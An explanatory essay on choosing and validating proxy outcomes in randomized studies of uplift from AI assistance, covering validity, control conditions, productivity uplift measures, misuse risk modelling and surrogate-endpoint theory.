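# Proxy Outcomes in Studies of Uplift from AI Assistance: Choosing, Piloting and Checking Them

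## What an uplift study measures, and what a proxy is

An uplift study is an experiment that estimates how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system, withhold it from others, set everyone the same work and compare the results. The method comes from medicine and economics, where the randomized controlled trial is the standard way to test whether a treatment causes an outcome. Researchers have since applied it to AI assistance in biology, cybersecurity, programming, law and teaching. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and all but one were randomized trials.

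The people who commission uplift studies usually care about an outcome outside the experiment, such as whether a chatbot would help an attacker do real damage or whether a company's programmers will ship better software next year. Researchers can't stage a real attack, and they can rarely wait a year to see the software. Instead they record a proxy, which is an outcome they can measure in the study, such as a test score, and use it to draw conclusions about the outcome they care about.

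### A small trial from start to finish

Suppose a city housing office is considering buying an AI assistant for its new caseworkers, who decide whether applicants qualify for rent support. The office recruits 80 trainees and randomly assigns 40 to each of two groups, called arms. Trainees in the AI arm get the assistant, the rulebook and a web browser. Trainees in the control arm get only the rulebook and the browser. These are the control condition, and the study measures the assistant's effect relative to it. The assistant would look better if the control arm had no browser, and worse if those trainees could also ask an experienced colleague.

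Trainees are assigned at random because they differ in keenness and experience. If they chose for themselves, the keener ones might pick the assistant, and their results would partly reflect their keenness. A random draw tends to spread these traits evenly, so that the arms' results differ only because of the assistant and chance.

Each trainee has 90 minutes to decide one invented application. An assessor who does not know which arm the trainee was in marks the decision right or wrong. This mark is the dependent variable, the quantity researchers record and compare. In the AI arm, 18 of 40 trainees decide correctly, a pass rate of 45 percent, compared with 12 of 40, or 30 percent, in the control arm.

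Subtracting one rate from the other gives a difference of 15 percentage points, or about 15 more correct decisions per 100 trainees. Dividing gives a ratio of 1.5, which statisticians call the risk ratio even when the outcome is a success. If 3 of 40 trainees had passed with the assistant and 2 of 40 without it, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would be 2.5 points. An employer who pays for each licence needs the difference, and a reader who sees only the ratio should ask for the two pass rates.

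Both figures also need a margin of uncertainty. With 40 people per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 6 points worse to 36 points better for the difference, and from 0.84 to 2.7 for the ratio. The assistant may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the pass rate.

For safety research, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They want to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools already allow, and they favor a ratio because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. They treat the resulting infinity as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This makes sense if unaided people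 cannot do the task, but a control arm with no successes is weak evidence of that. If the control arm's true pass rate were 7 percent, 40 people would still produce no passes about one time in twenty, and a single success in the AI arm would then make the ratio infinite.

Another weakness of score ratios is that they depend on where the scale starts. If a marking scheme adds 10 points for handing anything in, scores of 30 and 20 become 40 and 30, and their ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.33, though nobody's work has changed.

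### The proxy and the target outcome

The housing office wants to know whether its caseworkers would decide real claims correctly, month after month, if they used the assistant. That is the target outcome, the real-world result that the study is meant to inform. The proxy is whether a caseworker's decision on one invented application is marked correct.

The study task differs from the real one. The invented file is complete, but real claims arrive with missing payslips while others wait to be processed. An assistant that reads tidy files well might help less with real claims, or more. In safety research the difference is deliberate. Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to carry out an attack, so they pick harmless tasks that seem to draw on the same abilities. They also have to limit the routes a participant may take to keep the study manageable. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues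 interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

The measure, too, captures only part of performance. A right-or-wrong mark leaves out how long the decision took and whether the letter to the applicant made sense. *AI and the future of work*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much the result can depend on the measure. AISI randomly assigned 500 online participants to do office-style tasks with or without a model released in early 2025, and recorded the quality of the work, the time taken, and points scored per minute. On a monitoring task, AI raised quality by 22 percent and made no detectable difference to time. On a task that involved interpreting information for other people, it cut the time by 42 percent and made no detectable difference to quality. Recording only quality would have missed the benefit on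 the interpretation task, and recording only time would have missed the benefit on the monitoring task. Points per minute, which rose 61 percent across all the tasks, combines quality and time, but gives 10 points in five minutes the same score as 20 points in ten. That makes it a poor measure for a rent decision, where half an answer may be worth nothing.

A study's participants and length can also differ from the ones it is meant to represent. The trainees in the trial are not caseworkers with five years' experience, and 90 minutes is too short to learn how an assistant tends to behave. One of the experts in the interview study wanted to know about AI in legal work but recruited law students, because practicing lawyers cost too much. Security researchers want to know about criminals but have to study students or professionals instead. Volunteers can also differ from people who decline to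 take part. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that more and more software developers were declining to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small.

### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists sort such doubts into kinds of validity, using a scheme that the psychologist Donald Campbell and his colleagues developed for social science experiments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the scheme for AI and pairs each kind with a plain question.

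Construct validity is how well a study's tasks, measures and conditions represent the abstract concepts they stand for, such as "writing quality" or "programming skill". A study that measures writing quality by word count lacks construct validity. So does one that gives the AI arm both a chatbot and a training course, then credits the whole gain to the chatbot.

Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI caused the difference between the arms. In the housing trial, control trainees might use a chatbot on their phones, which is far easier than getting hold of a trial drug. The company behind the assistant might update it halfway through the trial. The weakest control trainees might drop out, which would raise the pass rate among those who stayed in the control arm and make the assistant look less useful than it is.

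External validity concerns how far the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of the AI. The border with construct validity is blurred. *Principles and Guidelines* lists a study that draws conclusions about software engineering from simple coding exercises as a failure of construct validity, and a study of short coding problems unlike professional work as a failure of external validity. Which label fits depends on what the researcher claimed, and the remedy is much the same. (The scheme also has a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether there is an effect at all and how precisely the data pin it down. The confidence interval belongs there.)

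Randomization secures only internal validity, and only in part. If the housing trial had 8,000 trainees, no dropouts and no cheating, the interval around the 15-point estimate would shrink to a few points, but the estimate would still describe one invented file. Randomization removes differences between the arms, but it cannot correct for limitations in the task, marking scheme, kind of participant or year, which both arms share. *Principles and Guidelines* states that "a causally identified effect on an invalid measure is not evidence of AI impact."

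Two RAND studies show how a sound trial can fail to answer the question that matters. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading AI models of 2025 and set everyone a series of security challenges. The estimates of uplift were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, and almost nobody in either arm completed the harder ones. Four weeks after RAND published this on May 28, 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to AI agents available that April, systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. The agents solved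 every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

The second study's results don't cast doubt on the first study's randomization. The trial measured what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but by the time it was published, policymakers needed to know what people could do with agents. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study also record how the AI performs alone. Running that condition on newer models late in the study would have exposed the problem before publication. The agents' success is also an imperfect proxy. It may overstate what a novice could do against a defended system because, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, the challenges had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

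### Who relies on the results, and what mistakes cost

AI developers use uplift studies to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Anthropic counts uplift trials, along with automated tests and expert reviews, as evidence on whether a new model crosses a catastrophic-risk threshold. It may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment. Governments also commission studies. AISI paid for RAND's trial, and AISI's office-task pilot informs UK labor policy. Employers want to know whether a tool is worth buying.

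A wrong uplift estimate has different consequences for each of them. A false alarm leads a developer or regulator to restrict a model that doctors and researchers could have used well, while false reassurance leads to the release, without safeguards, of a model that helps someone do grave harm. An employer usually makes a poor investment decision, such as paying for licences and retraining for an assistant that works well only on tidy files, or not buying a useful tool.

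Statistical advice differs depending on which error is considered worse. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want samples large enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, at the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, because a false positive in a young field can set a bad precedent. With the same number of participants, the stricter threshold misses more real effects, and keeping the usual 80 percent chance of detection would take about 70 percent more people. Vaccaro and colleagues have the stronger argument for safety decisions about dangerous capabilities, because a second study can correct a false alarm but cannot undo a catastrophe. The stricter threshold is the better default for claims that a product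 makes workers more productive. Both rules control only errors about the proxy, and a larger sample will not reveal that the study used the wrong task.

### The word "uplift"

Uplift is most usefully defined as the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison condition. The change can be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer. Some researchers prefer the neutral term "treatment effect". The review of tests on harmful tasks by Vaccaro and colleagues includes one in which teams with AI did slightly worse than teams without it (a ratio of 0.94), though the difference was not statistically significant.

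Some organizations use "uplift" only for help to people who intend harm, while others use it for any gain in performance. In Anthropic's reports on its expert reviews, "uplift" is a score from 0 to 4 that a specialist gives the model's assistance, with no control arm. In the company's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the biologists' median score was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time, and one chemist gave a 0.

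Even in productivity research, "uplift" can mean at least three things. In a note on how people switch tasks once they have AI, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (packages of code changes). Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The original work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 percent. The new work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 50 percent. Value uplift, the factor by which the value of the work rises once people are free to change what they do, lies in between. If that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by about 41 percent.

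The three measures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. If the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, they become 67, 124 and 200 percent. Their order also depends on people judging correctly where AI helps them and spending their time accordingly, and METR warns that it could reverse when they do not. Because value and speed can differ, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in spring 2026 how much more value they were creating with AI instead of how much faster they worked.

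## Deciding which real-world outcome the study is about

In METR's example, an engineer who finishes eight pull requests a day instead of four has become 33, 41 or 50 percent more productive, depending on the question being asked. More data won't settle which figure is right, so the designers of an uplift study have to decide what they want to know before they choose a measure.

### What to write down first

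A designer can start by writing down, in order, the decision the study will inform, the outcome that decision depends on, the people whose performance matters, the comparison condition, and the date the answer must apply to.

The housing office is deciding whether to buy one-year licences for next year's new caseworkers. The decision depends on how many more real claims those caseworkers would decide correctly with the assistant than with what new caseworkers have today: the rulebook, a browser and a senior colleague at the next desk. The answer must apply to next year, when the caseworkers will have months of practice and the vendor will probably have updated the product.

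Judged against this list, the office's trial has two flaws. The missing colleague probably made the assistant look better than it is, and the 90-minute limit probably made it look worse, so the 15-point estimate could be too high or too low.

The designer should then ask the decision-maker what they would do at each plausible result. If the office's director would buy the licences whether the result is 15 points or 2, the trial can't affect the purchase. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested surveying decision-makers and domain experts before launch about how good the proxy is.

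*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template sentence for checking finished claims, with blanks for the population and task, the AI access, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison, the study period and the scope. Designers can fill in most of them before recruiting anyone. They should add the decision and the date of use, which the template lacks.

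Two people can also seem to disagree about uplift because they have different outcomes in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions. Both statements can be true, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, the pace of progress rises with researcher productivity to the power 0.55, so researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double it. A company planning its staffing needs the figure for researcher productivity, while a regulator worried about the speed of AI development needs the figure for overall progress.

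### Skill today and skill in a few years

The date of use deserves the most care, because people often confuse how well users do with today's model now and how well they would do with it after years of practice and with better tools. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that safety teams often want to know about future use, while studies measure present use. Another expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

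Designers can partly close the gap by training participants, recruiting experienced users, or giving participants the best software now available for working with the model. They can also randomize separately within groups of similar AI experience to see how uplift changes with skill. But they can't include tools or models that nobody has built yet, so later advances can make a study outdated, as AI agents did to RAND's security trial.

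A study should look further ahead when the decision it informs is harder to reverse. The housing office can cancel its licences after a year, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw it. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back, so an estimate of present use covers only the start of the period that matters.

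Uplift doesn't always grow over time, because the control group's tools improve as well. If those tools come to include capable AI, the gap between the arms may shrink while both groups become more able to do harm. A forecast of uplift therefore has to predict how both arms will perform.

An estimate based on how people use AI now can be mistaken for a forecast. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), at Anthropic, asked Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would take with and without its help. The average estimated time saving was about 80 percent. From this they calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over the next decade. They presented the figure as an exercise and assumed that the models, and people's skill in using them, would stay as they were in 2025 for all ten years, but someone who reads only "over the next decade"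 could miss this.

### What the AI arm is compared with

Changing the control condition changes the target outcome. Suppose the housing office had run three more control arms alongside its original one, with the AI arm's pass rate still at 45 percent. The other pass rates below are invented, except the 30 percent from the original trial.

| What control trainees have | Control pass rate | Uplift | What the office learns |
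|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook only | 20% | +25 points | What the assistant and the browser add together |
| Rulebook and browser | 30% | +15 points | What the assistant adds for a trainee working alone |
| Rulebook, browser and last year's assistant | 38% | +7 points | Whether to upgrade |
| Rulebook, browser and a senior colleague | 50% | −5 points | Whether the assistant can replace the colleague's help |

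All four figures are correct, but an office could make the product look excellent by publishing only the first, and a rival vendor could make it look worse by quoting only the last.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including an AI-alone condition, and they call any gain that people working with the AI make over the AI alone "synergy." If the assistant alone decided 48 percent of cases correctly, the trainees would be lowering its accuracy, and the office would have to ask whether trainees should make these decisions at all.

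The usual control group in safety research has the internet but no AI, which has become hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now build in AI and that websites carry AI-written text. Some developers therefore limit the control group to something like "2023 level online resources". This gives a cleaner comparison, but with conditions that no longer exist. It suits a policymaker who wants to know how much AI has added to a danger in total, whereas a company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what that model adds to the ones attackers can already use.

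The company's comparison can hide a large cumulative uplift. If each of five successive models adds 4 points to the pass rate of the one before, each developer can truthfully report a small uplift while the total reaches 20 points. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. The best protection is to use today's alternatives as the control arm and also report the result against a reference that stays the same from study to study. An extra arm costs money or leaves fewer people in each of the others, but without a fixed reference nobody will notice the accumulation.

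### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Studies of productivity face another choice, because people who get AI change what they work on. METR distinguishes three measures, and Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics. Let *s* be the hours a task takes without AI and *f* the hours it takes with AI. Let *m* be the number of times someone does the task in a day before AI arrives, and *n* the number afterwards. Then, adding up over all tasks:

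- Uplift on old tasks = total of *s* × *m* ÷ total of *f* × *m*
- Uplift on new tasks = total of *s* × *n* ÷ total of *f* × *n*
- Uplift in value = value of the new day's work ÷ value of the old day's work

A ratio of 1.33 means an uplift of 33 percent. The "new tasks" are everything the person does once AI is available, including work done without AI.

The engineer in METR's example goes from four documents and four pull requests a day to four documents and eight pull requests, so the ratios are 8 ÷ 6 on old tasks and 12 ÷ 8 on new ones. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, neither kind of work is worth much without the other, and an even split of the day is best with or without AI. Value then rises from 4 to the square root of 32, about 5.66.

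Value uplift falls in the middle because the engineer could have chosen a different mix of work. With AI, the engineer could have done one and a third old days' work in eight hours, producing 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which would be worth 1.33 times the old day. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, and value uplift is at least 33 percent.

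Without AI, the engineer could copy only two thirds of the new day in eight hours. The engineer had that option before AI arrived and preferred four hours of each, so the old day must be worth at least two thirds of the new one. This sets the upper limit on the new day's value at 1.5 times the old day's.

Economists know this argument from measuring the cost of living. If hours per task are prices and the working day is a household's budget, AI cuts the price of some goods. The Laspeyres index is the cost of the old shopping basket at new prices divided by its cost at old prices, and the Paasche index is the same ratio for the new basket. Uplift on old tasks is one divided by the Laspeyres index of hours (6 ÷ 8 in the example), and uplift on new tasks is one divided by the Paasche index (8 ÷ 12). METR traces the inequality to Konüs, who published it in 1924. *Re-examining the Cost-of-Living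 Index and the Biases of Price Indices* (Dumagan and Mount, 1997) explains that the US consumer price index, which used the Laspeyres formula, tended to overstate rises in the cost of living because a fixed basket ignores people switching to goods that have become relatively cheap. For the same reason, uplift on old tasks understates the gain from AI.

The same calculation applies to METR's extreme case, in which AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one and a document still takes an hour. Before AI, spending four hours on each kind of work yields four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. With AI, it yields four of each. The original output would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 67 percent. The new output would take 24 hours by hand instead of 8, an uplift of 200 percent. Value rises from about 1.79 to 4, or 124 percent.

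Someone who knows only the outer two figures can estimate the middle one by multiplying them and taking the square root. This is the equivalent of the Fisher index, which *CPI Theory Chapter 1 Introduction* (2021) defines as the geometric average of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. The square root of 1.33 × 1.5 is 1.41, and the square root of 1.67 × 3 is 2.24. These match the value uplifts exactly, because the engineer splits the day evenly between two kinds of work. In other cases the result is an approximation, but a firm can calculate it without a formula for value.

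### When the inequality fails

The proof assumes that the engineer has the same goal and the same hours before and after, knows how long each task takes, and chooses the most valuable mix. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much (homogeneity of degree one). That isn't true of many jobs. For example, a team that needs one safety report a month gains nothing from a second. In those jobs, value uplift has to mean how much longer it would take, without AI, to reach a given level of value, and the answer can differ between the old level and the new one. The old-level answer can't be lower than the uplift on old tasks, and the new-level answer can't be higher than the uplift on new tasks, but either answer may fall outside the range between those two uplifts.

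Mistaken beliefs can reverse the order. If the engineer in the mild example wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents, they might spend six hours on documents and two on pull requests, finishing six documents and four pull requests. This work would have taken ten hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 25 percent, below the 33 percent on old tasks. Value rises by only 22 percent, less than either. Such mistakes are realistic. Kwa recounts that the open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR adds that people may also use AI to learn or experiment, which brings benefits later, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

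Each measure suits a different decision. A contractor who must deliver a fixed list of work needs to know the uplift on old tasks. An employer whose staff can choose their work needs to know the uplift in value, and uplift on new tasks is at best an upper limit on that. The designer also needs to consider which tasks enter the trial. In METR's 2025 trial, developers chose their tasks before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, warns that this makes trials hard to compare over time, because developers who are used to AI will choose different tasks. A later trial could show a larger speedup because the mix of tasks changed, even if the AI has not improved.

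### Cadillac tasks

New-task uplift differs most from value for work that people do only because AI made it easier. Cunningham compares this to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota instead of making every car cheaper, and METR calls such work a "Cadillac task". A buyer who would never have paid full price for the Cadillac gains something from the discount, but far less than the amount of the discount.

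Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in half an hour that would have taken 12.5 hours by hand, then spends the other 7.5 hours of the day on the usual work, which AI doesn't speed up. The day's output would take 20 hours by hand instead of 8, so uplift on new tasks is 150 percent. Uplift on old tasks is zero. The engineer gave up half an hour of ordinary work for the dashboard, so it is worth at least that much. It is worth less than 12.5 hours of ordinary work, or the engineer would have built it before. The true gain is therefore between zero and almost 150 percent, and timing data can't narrow that range. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

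Programmers probably often use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, they estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included dashboards, exploratory work and projects to scale things up, some of which may have been valuable.

For this reason, researchers who estimate time savings from records of AI use treat their results as upper limits. METR (2026) had an AI judge estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR's researcher believed that the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. In the second quarter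 of 2026, 8 percent of their working days produced code that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours. Nobody produced that much code in a day by hand, so these days are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up the tasks engineers did before they had it.

The distinction also shows a weakness in Tamkin and McCrory's projection. As METR reconstructs it, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of US work, weighted by wages, and Claude makes those tasks five times as fast. A standard formula multiplies the share by the natural logarithm of the speedup (0.11 × 1.61) to give a total gain of roughly 17 percent, which is the projected 1.8 points a year when spread over ten years.

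The 11 percent comes from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. METR thinks the estimate is too high because the fivefold speedup comes from the requests people chose to bring to Claude. The catalogue also describes old tasks, which should push the estimate the other way. One O*NET entry covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and letters, and the calculation applies the fivefold speedup to every hour under that entry. But a clerk may write memos five times as fast with Claude, and write more of them, while a letter that needs three phone calls first takes as long as before.

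Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report revised the projection, cutting it to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year after discounting for tasks where Claude fails. Without that discount, the projection was 0.7 to 0.9 points if workers cannot easily substitute one task for another, and 2.2 to 2.6 if they can. Both adjustments give every task within an O*NET entry the same speedup, so METR's objection still applies.

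### From one step to the whole threat

In misuse research, the outcome of interest is harm in the world, but a trial usually covers only one part of the path to it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break up that path by estimating how many people or groups might attempt an attack, how often each would try in a year, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a success would do. They first estimate these for a world without AI, using historical records where possible, and then ask experts how AI would change each one.

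Suppose ten groups each attempt an attack twice a year. The attack has four steps, and a group's chances of succeeding at each step are 50, 80, 10 and 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, so with 20 attempts the expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 a year. If each successful attack does $5 million in damage, the expected damage is $2 million a year.

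If AI raises the chance of success at the 80 percent step by ten percentage points, expected damage rises by an eighth, to $2.25 million. The same increase at the 10 percent step doubles expected damage. Even perfect help at the 80 percent step would raise expected damage by only a quarter. A designer who can study only one step should usually pick the one that attackers are least likely to manage without AI. In this model, multiplying the pass rate at one step multiplies expected damage by the same ratio. This is a better reason for Vaccaro and colleagues' preference for ratios than the convenience of comparing tasks.

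The ratio applies to the final outcome only if AI changes nothing else. A trial of one step cannot show whether AI would attract more groups or let each try more often. It misses AI's help in planning and in choosing what to do next, and any route that avoids the step. Participants usually start with sound materials, whereas an attacker has to work with any flaws left by earlier steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study that applies the method to cyberattacks, describes early steps that attackers almost never fail but can do well or badly. A pass rate would show no uplift at such a step, even if AI helped attackers do it better and so made later steps easier.

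Testing the whole path at once would avoid some of these problems, but it needs far more people. A trial needs about 200 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent at the hardest step, at the conventional 0.05 threshold. It needs more than 1,100 in each arm to detect the matching rise from 2 to 4 percent for the whole path. Wider steps are a compromise. Murray and colleagues warn that narrow steps, though easier to estimate, leave out routes that an expert judging a broader step would have considered.

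The threat model also determines who should take part in the study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that a truly representative sample is probably impossible to recruit, and that design choices should match the threat being studied. If that threat is an organized group, a trial of students working alone leaves out the help group members would give one another, with or without AI.

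## When a proxy can stand in for the real outcome

Multiplying one step's pass rate along an attack path, or predicting a year of rent decisions from one invented application, works only if a pass means the same thing with AI as without it. Decades ago, medical statisticians worked out what this requires, because drug trials face the same difficulty. A cancer treatment's effect on survival may take years to appear, so researchers measure a surrogate endpoint that changes sooner, such as tumor size. Economists have since adopted the theory for programs whose benefits arrive late, such as smaller school classes and job training.

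### Prentice's criterion

By a common definition in the 1980s, a measure was a surrogate if it was easier to record than the outcome researchers cared about and correlated well with it. Prentice (1989) gave a stricter definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Under his definition, a measure is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on the measure is also a valid test for an effect on the real outcome.

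He then turned the definition into a condition on data. Let *W* be the arm (1 with AI, 0 without), *S* the proxy and *Y* the real outcome. In its simplest form the condition is

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

For a proxy to stand in for the real outcome, knowing a participant's study arm must not help predict that outcome once their proxy result is known. Prentice wrote this condition for death rates that change over time as λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)), where *x* is the treatment and *S*(*t*) is the proxy's history up to time *t*. He added that the proxy must also predict the outcome, since otherwise a treatment could change the proxy without changing anything that matters.

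With a pass-or-fail test, people who get the same result must be equally likely to succeed in reality, whichever arm they were in. Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how hard it is to meet this condition for both results. He asked whether researchers could count "advanced" cancers instead of deaths when comparing screening programs. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis hardly ever die of the disease, but narrow enough that women with one face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Pass marks have a similar problem. A low mark leaves a wide range of ability among those who pass, from barely competent to excellent, and a high mark leaves a wide range among those who fail. In either case, AI may change the mix within the group.

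Prentice also insisted that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Smoking records may be adequate for comparing anti-smoking lessons, but not for judging a pill meant to prevent lung cancer. By the same reasoning, a homework score that compares two textbooks fairly may be useless for comparing a textbook with a chatbot. So even if a test predicted success well before AI, that is weak evidence that it can measure AI's effect.

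### The CAST heart-drug trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged. The trial tested whether it did.

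In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra heartbeats. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already done well on the proxy. The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study*. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

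The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected survival in some other way, so a patient whose extra beats a drug had stopped was not as safe as one who had never had them. In Prentice's terms, treatment still helped predict death among patients with the same proxy result.

Better monitoring might not have revealed that the drugs were killing patients. Fainting, heart failure, chest pain and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both arms, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) pointed out that drug-company records covering more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of the danger. Finding it took a randomized comparison that counted deaths.

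### How a rising pass rate can hide falling success

An invented example shows how the same reversal could happen with AI. A college gives its trainee bookkeepers a take-home exercise. Before AI, 80 percent of trainees who pass go on to keep a real client's accounts without serious errors, as do 20 percent of those who fail. In the college's trial, 40 percent of trainees pass without AI and 70 percent pass with it.

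Using the old success rates, the college predicts that 44 percent of trainees without AI will succeed (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20) and 62 percent of those with it (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), a gain of 18 points. But if AI also lowers the success rate to 50 percent among those who pass, true success in the AI arm is 41 percent (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20), which is worse than without AI.

| | Pass | Succeed after passing | Succeed after failing | Succeed overall |
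|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| With AI, if a pass means what it used to | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| With AI, if it adds passes but no skill | 70% | 54% | 20% | 44% |
| With AI, if it also does harm | 70% | 50% | 20% | 41% |

Passing predicts success in every row. Even in the last row, trainees who pass are two and a half times as likely to succeed as those who fail, so a college that checked only whether its exercise still correlated with good bookkeeping would see no problem. To detect the problem, the college would have to compare people who pass with AI to people who pass without it.

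In the third row, the AI lifts half of the failing trainees over the pass mark without changing their abilities, so they still succeed 20 percent of the time. Counting them as passers lowers the success rate among passers to 54 percent, but overall success doesn't change. A rate below 54 percent means that the AI has made some trainees worse bookkeepers, perhaps because they would have learned something by struggling through the exercise without it.

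The same arithmetic gives a designer a way to test how fragile a result is:

True effect = predicted effect + (AI arm's pass rate × change in success among passers) + (AI arm's failure rate × change in success among failers)

In the example, this is 18 − 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 0, or −3 points. Before anyone has data on real clients, the college can calculate that a drop of about 26 points among passers would cancel the predicted gain, and then ask experienced bookkeepers whether such a drop is believable.

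### The surrogate index

One measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures in *The Surrogate Index*. Their method needs a trial that recorded only the early measures and an older dataset that recorded both those measures and the final outcome. The older dataset doesn't need to include the treatment.

Researchers use the older data to build a formula that predicts the final outcome from the early measures. They apply it to everyone in the trial, and the prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated effect is the average index in the treated arm minus the average in the control arm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in old school records each extra point in math goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.3 percentage points higher.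 If smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points. The weight on each score comes from the old data rather than the researchers' judgment.

For this to work, the trial must be properly randomized (or adjusted to the same effect), and the early measures taken together must meet Prentice's criterion. Athey and colleagues add a requirement that earlier writers had mostly left unstated, which they call comparability. The early measures and the final outcome must relate in the same way in the old data and in the trial:

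P(*Y* | *S*, old data) = P(*Y* | *S*, trial)

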